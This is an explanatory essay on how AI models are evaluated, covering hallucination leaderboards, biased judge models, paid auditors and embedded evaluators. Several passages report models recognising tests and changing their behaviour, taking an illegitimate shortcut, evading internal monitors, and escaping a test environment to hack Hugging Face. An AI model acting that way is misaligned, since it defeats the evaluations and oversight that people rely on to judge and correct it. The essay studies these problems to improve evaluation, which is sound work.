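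Two company-run leaderboards deal with this problem differently. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, publishes one of them, AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so *p* is 1. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages developers to build models that attempt every question.

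The other leaderboard belongs to Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives a model more than 7,700 articles to summarize and counts the summaries that contain unsupported material. If the model refuses to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles the model summarized.

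The table applies these rules to the two imaginary models. Vectara's test uses summaries rather than questions, so its row applies only Vectara's rule for refusals.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 45 | A |
| Right minus wrong (AA-Omniscience net score) | 30 | 40 | B |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not right (AA-Omniscience hallucination rate) | 75% | 9% | B |
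| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted (Vectara) | 33% | 10% | B |

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate shows what a model does when it doesn't know something, but it can rise when a model improves. If Model A learned the answers to the ten questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 30 wrong and none declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 75% to 100%, even though it gave no more wrong answers than before. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Vectara guards against this by limiting its main list to models that answer at least 95% of the time, which would exclude both A and B.

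Real models show the same trade-off. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score at the start of November 2026, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, so a penalty below about half a point per wrong answer would put Fable 5.1 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, though its net score implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Each model ranked first on a different measure, and its maker could advertise that result.

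Scores on this test have risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best scored 13. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

Gemini 3 Pro, the best model of that month, did badly on Vectara's leaderboard, missing the top 25 with a hallucination rate of 13.6%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 3.3%. The two benchmarks can rank models differently because AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall and whether it admits ignorance, while Vectara tests whether it sticks to a text it is given. A buyer who wants contract summaries should care more about Vectara's test, but both companies call what they measure hallucination.

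Weights matter again when a company includes such a score in an overall ranking. Raschka explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' main index and the share of non-hallucinated responses makes up 5%. With those weights, Model A would score 7.3 points out of 15 and Model B would score 9.0. Model B scores higher even though accuracy has twice the weight, because the two models' hallucination rates differ so much.

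### When a model does the grading

Evaluators use judge models because having people read every transcript would be too expensive. To check their judge, Ren and colleagues labeled 150 MASK examples by hand. The automated labels matched the hand labels 86.4% of the time, leaving about 20 disagreements. If such errors are equally common for every model, they make differences between models harder to see but mostly don't change their ranking.

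Errors that favor one developer are more serious. Suppose two models each lie in 30 of 100 conversations, and the judge misses three of the first model's lies and nine of the second's. The published lie rates will be 27% and 21%. The judge might miss more of the second model's lies if both came from the same developer, which would have trained them on similar ideas of what a good answer looks like.

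In a study for OpenAI, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sent 10,000 prompts from real conversations to 15 models made by OpenAI and three competitors. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They didn't tell the judge which model had written each answer, but they warned that it might still be "marking its own homework".

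When the grading was repeated with a judge based on o3, an older OpenAI model, only five of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models switched places in the ranking. This rules out a quirk peculiar to one judge, but not a preference that OpenAI's models share, because OpenAI made both judges.

A comparison with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long artificial conversations designed to elicit serious misconduct from a model, provides better evidence. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. If OpenAI's judge had strongly favored OpenAI's models, its ranking should have differed more from one produced with a competitor's tool. A mild bias could still have raised OpenAI's scores without changing the ranking. A more thorough check would have judge models from several developers grade the same answers, have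 people grade a sample, and test whether each judge's mistakes favor models from its own developer.

Specialized graders raise a different commercial question, because the company that scores the models may also sell the grader. Vectara's detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Moving the threshold to 0.4 would lower many models' reported rates without any change to their summaries. Vectara sells the detector, and it ended the post introducing its harder leaderboard by offering customers the detector and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. Higher rates make both products look more necessary. Vectara had a good technical reason to make the leaderboard harder, since the best models had bunched together on the old test. Its researchers have also been open about the grader's weaknesses. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness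 in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues give the limits of current detectors as their reason for building a second leaderboard with a different grader.

### Models that recognize a test

Engineers wrote code that let Nvidia's driver detect 3DMark03 and many phones detect benchmark apps by name. An AI model can detect a test without such code, for example because an email is too convenient or a company's files contain only the documents needed for a moral dilemma. If the model then behaves differently, its score is no longer a guide to ordinary use, as with a benchmark special, even if no one intended it. OpenAI observes that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already affected some alignment evaluation results.

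Estimates of how often models recognize evaluations depend on how evaluators measure it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the policy institute IAPS, draws on UK AISI tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for remarks like "this looks like a test" would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

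In a newer system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tries to measure whether the model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a judge score each audit transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know the audit results are less reliable but can't correct for it.

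*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Evaluation awareness can also distort comparisons, because some models show more of it than others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference between two Claude models without prompting either to consider whether it was in a test.

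A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, which would flatter its developer. A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found such an improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a situation with an easy but illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

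OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). All six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable situations during real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correctly describing to it what the evaluation measured raised the success rate substantially, while an incorrect description lowered it.

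These results conflict less than they first appear to, because peralice's sentence also told the model what the test was about. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can behave as the testers hope, while one that guesses wrongly may treat a safety warning as an obstacle to overcome. The resulting score can therefore be too high or too low. This error is harder to handle than a benchmark special, which reliably raises the score, and a developer may have a legitimate complaint about a test that makes its model look bad.

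### Which remedies from computing still help?

Fixed settings and published configurations are at least as useful for AI models as they were for processors. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful to MASK's prompts, the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, rose by 12.2%. If one developer ran the test with such an instruction and its competitors ran it without one, their scores would not be comparable. SPEC's base score uses common compiler options, and an AI evaluation could similarly use one standard set of instructions for every model and report any specially tuned result separately.

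The list of settings has to be longer than SPEC's, though. It should include the model's exact version, the instructions it received, how much reasoning it could do, and which judge graded it with which prompt. Governments have begun to agree on the principle. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarizes the views of a network of nine countries and the European Union. The members want evaluators to state what each test is for, publish methods that others can in principle repeat, estimate uncertainty, and read transcripts for signs that something went wrong. They have not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be, or how much detail to share when it could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

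Publishing test items works less well for honesty than for speed. SPEC could give every vendor the source code of its programs because the vendor still had to make them run fast. A developer that has the questions of an honesty test can train its model to give the approved answers to those questions and change little else. MASK therefore keeps 500 of its 1,500 examples private. Publishing questions does not always damage a test, however. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions of its current test, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991.

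Repeating a test exactly is also a much weaker check on honesty and safety scores than on speed. The TPC can hold vendors to its 2% limit because a computer's speed varies so little between runs. Suppose two evaluators each hold 500 conversations with a model that lies 10% of the time. By chance, one could easily measure 8.5% and the other 11.5%, even if both ran the test properly. Repeating the same prompts may also confirm only that the model recognizes them. A second evaluator learns more from new prompts of the same kind, provided both evaluators publish their margins of error.

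Testers used to rename benchmark apps so that phones wouldn't recognize them, and a similar way of disguising tests looks promising for language models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations from an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. Because the conversations are real, they contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. However, only the developer has recent conversations of this kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes an approach that combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

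### Can an imperfect test still rank models?

A developer or evaluator could accept all these difficulties and reply that a buyer usually wants to know which of several models is better, not exactly how honest each one is. A test that overstates every model's honesty by the same amount still ranks the models correctly.

Besides comparing competitors, Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could do without OpenAI's private data, and their results support this reply. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies. Then they compared the rate of each kind of misconduct with OpenAI's estimates from actual use. Although the conversations were two to three years out of date and many were very short, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of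 the real rate. Because the frequency of the problems varied ten-thousandfold, that is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one.

The near-perfect agreement with Petri is also impressive, given how little the two tests have in common. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the tests may agree because both mainly measure general quality, such as sensible refusals and careful handling of uncertainty, rather than rare and serious deception. The test agreed less closely with real use. When they ranked the five OpenAI models on each of 18 kinds of misconduct, the average correlation between the test ranking and the ranking from real use was 0.57.

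Rankings are therefore most useful when the models differ a lot and the buyer's use resembles the test. They are a poor basis for choosing between two models a point apart, and a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also needs to know the rate of misconduct. Rankings are weakest for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and are what developers now sell most actively. For six kinds of misconduct connected with agents, WildChat's prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds.

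## Does who pays change what evaluators find?

A client's money could influence every choice in an honesty test, from the definition of a lie to the passing score. Most of the good evidence on whether money has this effect comes from pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials, where researchers could compare evaluators paid by different parties and sometimes check their findings against what later happened.

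### What leniency is worth

As an invented example, suppose a developer rehires a lenient evaluator after 90% of jobs and a strict one after 60%. An evaluator whose chance of another job is always *r* can expect 1/(1 − *r*) jobs in all, so the lenient one can expect 10 and the strict one 2.5. If both charge the same fee and have the same costs per job, the lenient evaluator can expect four times the total profit.

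Now suppose someone might expose a lenient report, and that exposure would end the evaluator's business. If the chance of exposure is *q* per job, the lenient evaluator gets another job with probability 0.9(1 − *q*). This equals the strict evaluator's 0.6 when *q* is one-third. The lenient evaluator is therefore more likely to get another job unless the chance of exposure is at least one in three on every job, which is hard to reach when buyers can seldom tell a lenient report from a strict one.

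In a back-check, someone else repeats part of an evaluator's work to see whether the report was true. The table shows what happens if back-checks cover a random 20% of jobs and always catch any leniency in them. It also shows what happens if an administrator assigns work without regard to past verdicts, so that every evaluator has an 80% chance of another job.

| Arrangement | Expected jobs if lenient | Expected jobs if strict |
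|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, no back-checks | 10 | 2.5 |
| Client chooses, 20% back-checked | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Administrator assigns, no back-checks | 5 | 5 |
| Administrator assigns, 20% back-checked | 2.8 | 5 |

Back-checks cut the value of leniency by almost two-thirds, but an evaluator still benefits from being lenient when the client chooses who does the evaluation. Assigning evaluators to clients removes the reward for pleasing the client, but assignment alone doesn't reward care, so an evaluator could skip half the tests and do just as well. When evaluators are both assigned and back-checked, they benefit more from being strict.

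The size of the fee matters too, because thorough testing costs more than a quick look. If the fee doesn't cover that cost, an evaluator that does five honest jobs loses money on all five. The same calculation applies to an evaluator that takes no fees, if "rehired" means "invited to test the next model".

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had a client-pays system for pollution audits since 1996. Factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind of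 plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new audit system. Their sample was all 473 plants they found eligible for such audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

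Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to use. A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

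Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors the plants had chosen reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, while the colleges reported 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant attracts little attention. Of their readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

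Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 81%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the central fund paid. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered, not just the character of the people it attracted. The new system didn't end false reporting, though. A suspicious number of readings still fell just below the particle limit.

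About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities for most readings above ten times the limit, but seldom for those only slightly over, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from a truthful report. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

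The experiment could not separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every plant that got an assigned auditor also got the central payment and the back-checks, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else might have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks are weak if plants can still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation, and without back-checks an auditor can simply keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might not get the same result.

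The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors often seem to have made up their figures, whereas an AI evaluator usually runs the tests and has subtler ways to please a client. The researchers also warn that the results could weaken over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### When a rating agency changed paymasters

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two leading agencies rated the same bonds for different customers.

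*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

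The rise was modest. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put it at about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that would bring it larger fees or had lower credit quality. Issuers of lower-quality bonds had more reason to want a better rating. A neutral change in method should have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

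This doesn't prove that S&P's later ratings were less accurate, since its earlier ones may have been too harsh. Investors also have a stake in ratings, since those who own a bond gain from a high rating and those betting against it gain from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that investor-paid raters lean toward their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. The AI equivalent might be an evaluator whose donors worry about dangerous AI and are disappointed by a reassuring report.

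### Does competition or reputation keep raters honest?

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where a third agency, Fitch, had a larger share of bond ratings. The two agencies' ratings in those industries also had a weaker connection to the interest rates that investors demanded. Politicians and regulators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings, and Becker and Milbourn tested this by comparing industries where Fitch grew at different rates. In the median industry, Fitch's share grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

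S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. This would be a serious loss, because ratings are meant to separate safe borrowers from risky ones.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduces what an agency can expect to earn from a good reputation, so it has less incentive to give up income now by refusing to inflate a client's rating. They doubt that issuers were simply choosing whichever agency would rate them highest, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially all publicly issued corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer paid.

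Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to account for such differences, so the disagreement is about whether they succeeded. Becker and Milbourn also mention cases where competition appeared to help. Insurance ratings became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and competition seems to improve the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by investors and whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. There is little support for assuming that having more AI evaluators will make each one stricter, but it would be rash to conclude that AI needs fewer of them.

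The agencies argue that their reputation is worth more to them than any client. Covitz and Harrison (2004) found some support for this in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. If an agency delayed a downgrade to protect a client, bond prices would reflect the trouble before the rating did. The researchers examined about 2,000 rating changes and the matching bond prices, and concluded that concern for reputation influenced the agencies more than conflicts of interest did.

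More recent support comes from a study of 537 companies between 2003 and 2015, described in *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022). The researchers looked at the "soft adjustments" that rating agencies make after applying their formulas. Agencies used this discretion more carefully for risky companies, and they were much less likely to misrate companies that later went bankrupt. Sam Bonsall, one of the researchers, argues that a wrong rating is more conspicuous in such cases, as when a company with a top rating collapses a year later.

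These results are compatible with S&P's behavior in the 1970s, because an agency can be careful when a mistake would embarrass it but still be generous when nobody is likely to find out. Concern for reputation therefore protects the public best where failures are easy to see.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined evidence from 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones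 would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 19% to 51%).

Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The results on harmful side effects were too uncertain to show whether sponsored studies differed from others. The reviewers also checked for poor methods and found that sponsored studies were, if anything, better at concealing from participants and staff who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

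*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs, tested against the same rivals, under different funders. Comparing the same drugs avoids the problem that companies might fund more promising ones. Overall, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

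Most of this gap came from trials that were never published. The effect of sponsorship shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, whereas differences in dosage, length and patients explained little of the gap. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other things changed in those years, but the decline is consistent with this explanation, because a company finds it harder to hide a trial that is already on a public list. Unpublished trials may also explain why the checks in the Cochrane review found so little, since inspecting published trials can't reveal unpublished ones.

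Selective reporting can distort the record on AI models in the same way. Sharing control of the funding may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are not typical, though, and companies may prefer to fund a trial alone when they expect a favorable result.

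### Bias the evaluator doesn't notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. People examine unwelcome evidence closely and let welcome evidence pass, so an accountant can approve a client's doubtful figures and sincerely think they are fine. On this theory, which they call "moral seduction", the account given so far, in which evaluators deliberately weigh fees against the risk of exposure, is often wrong.

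*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which connecting people with an interested party swayed their judgment, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

Behavioral evaluation leaves a lot of room for unintentional bias. Suppose a model clearly lies in 20 of 1,000 test conversations and gives a borderline answer in another 40. A grader who counts a quarter of the borderline answers as lies will report a lie rate of 3%, while one who counts three-quarters will report 5%. Both could defend every decision without feeling dishonest.

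Nelson, a critic of this case for accounting reform, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data first. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had used such arguments to protect its income. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable at the time, since the Gujarat experiment was still years away.

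Unconscious bias can't explain everything in the Gujarat audits, because an auditor who reports a reading without taking it almost certainly knows it. Deliberate and unconscious bias call for different remedies. The threat of punishment may deter evaluators who lie, but it has little effect on those who are sure they are right. Assigning evaluators to clients removes the reason to favor the client in either case, and a back-check gives a sincere evaluator a second result to explain.

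### How much of this applies to AI evaluators?

None of the AI cases described earlier measures the effect of payment. The 2026 count of evaluations in system cards traced who paid for them but didn't test whether the payers changed the findings. Even if OpenAI's models did worse on FrontierMath's holdout problems, OpenAI's access to the other problems could explain the difference without any leniency by Epoch AI.

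OpenAI's ranking of models closely matches the one from Anthropic's Petri tool, which is a little reassuring. But both rankings came from developers doing their own testing, so the match is little evidence of how an outside firm behaves when it hopes for another contract.

A better study would follow Oostrom's method and compare tests of the same model for the same behavior under different funders. By a rough calculation, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, fewer than 40 independent evaluations in each funding group would be needed to detect false passes on the scale found in Gujarat. Detecting a bias like the one in drug trials, which raised favorable results from 50% to about 64%, would take around 200 in each group. The system cards in the 2026 count cited only about 166 outside evaluations in total, on many different subjects. A bias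 as large as the one in drug trials could therefore exist in AI evaluation today without showing up clearly in the public record.

Until there is better evidence, the value of the comparisons depends on how similar the markets are. One obvious difference is the number of clients. A rating agency has so many that it can risk offending one, and if it were caught flattering one, it could lose the trust of everyone else. The evaluator in the earlier example had only one client. If exposure would also lose it 20 jobs from other clients, leniency would become unprofitable once the chance of exposure rose above about 3%, instead of 33%. An evaluator that depends on two or three AI developers is much closer to the single-client case, so the reputation defense is weaker for it than for Moody's. However, skilled evaluators are scarce, and a developer that wants a respected name on its safety report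 can't easily replace one.

AI failures are also generally harder to see than bankruptcies, which have a date and make the news. Some AI failures are just as public, and an evaluator that had recently cleared the model would have reason to fear them. But a user misled by a model will seldom trace the harm back to a lenient test. If AI evaluators behave like the agencies in the study of risky companies, they will be most careful about dangers that would make the news and least careful about everyday dishonesty.

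It may never become clear whether an AI evaluator's findings were right. Corporate bonds eventually get repaid or default, though Becker and Milbourn note that agencies may first rate one 10 or even 20 years before it matures. The Gujarat researchers could check a reading within weeks by having a second team measure the same smokestack with the same equipment. AI is easier to check in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model for another evaluator to test, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But the second evaluator would still have no instrument that measures honesty. If the first reports a 3% lie rate and the second 5%, the difference may come from leniency, a different definition of lying, or the model's recognition that it is being tested. A back-check could reliably show that an evaluator skipped tests or ignored obvious lies. It would be much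 less useful for deciding who was right about borderline answers, where a client's influence is hardest to detect.

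## How independent are evaluators working inside AI companies?

An outsider with a subscription can verify tests of a finished chatbot but learns little about how the model behaved during training or when the developer used it internally. An evaluator working inside the company can find out much more, but only while the company allows that access.

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent for its own programming work, and the agent tries to evade its monitors in one task out of 10,000. An outsider who runs 2,000 similar tasks on the public version has an 18% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰), assuming the public version behaves the same way. An evaluator who can search the records of 100,000 internal tasks should find about ten cases. But if the developer hands over only the records of teams that had no trouble, the evaluator may find none and honestly report that.

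### From a remote connection to a desk in the building

Most outside testers have worked through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model and read its answers without seeing the systems around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that this access varies. Some evaluators have received early versions of a model, versions without the usual refusals, or the strongest models a developer uses internally.

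The early version of a model that evaluators test may differ from the one the public gets. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its launch in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that after this test, ARC still needed to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks) before anyone could reliably judge the model OpenAI launched.

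Evaluators learn more when they can read a developer's internal documents and interview its staff. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. An embedded evaluator can also use the developer's monitoring systems and training environments, and can follow up on a surprising result without negotiating a new agreement.

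Some questions about AI behavior are hard to answer without working inside the company. For example, developers use automated monitors to flag suspicious actions by their internal agents, and evaluators have to try to get past a monitor to find out whether it works. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

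Evaluators working inside a company may still have limited access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *Embedded Assessments*, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

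Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because a visitor may come across trade secrets unrelated to the evaluation. Evaluators can also be hacked. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Working on site reduces the risk from hacking because the most sensitive material can stay in the developer's offices.

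*Embedded Assessments* proposes terms meant to protect both evaluators and developers. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. If managers left a serious problem unresolved, the evaluators could take it to the board or a similar body, and in the worst cases the matter would go to the government.

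### The agreements of autumn 2026

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described there, the pledge would let a company choose its own evaluator and set the terms.

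On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

Сизов (2026) describes more of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, published on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, including customer data, privileged legal communications and information about model architectures. METR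 can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the daily work, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there and banks cannot remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

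OpenAI announced its program in November, with staff from four outside organizations, after a second short visit by METR and Redwood. One employee from each spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. Evaluators who had stayed at OpenAI could have tested the patches.

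### How METR has judged Anthropic

METR has published several critical reviews of Anthropic, whose cooperation it needs. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems with its sample size and wording, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

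The October review, which is closer to behavioral evaluation, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

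METR's reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was able to tell readers that deeper access had made its opinion less favorable.

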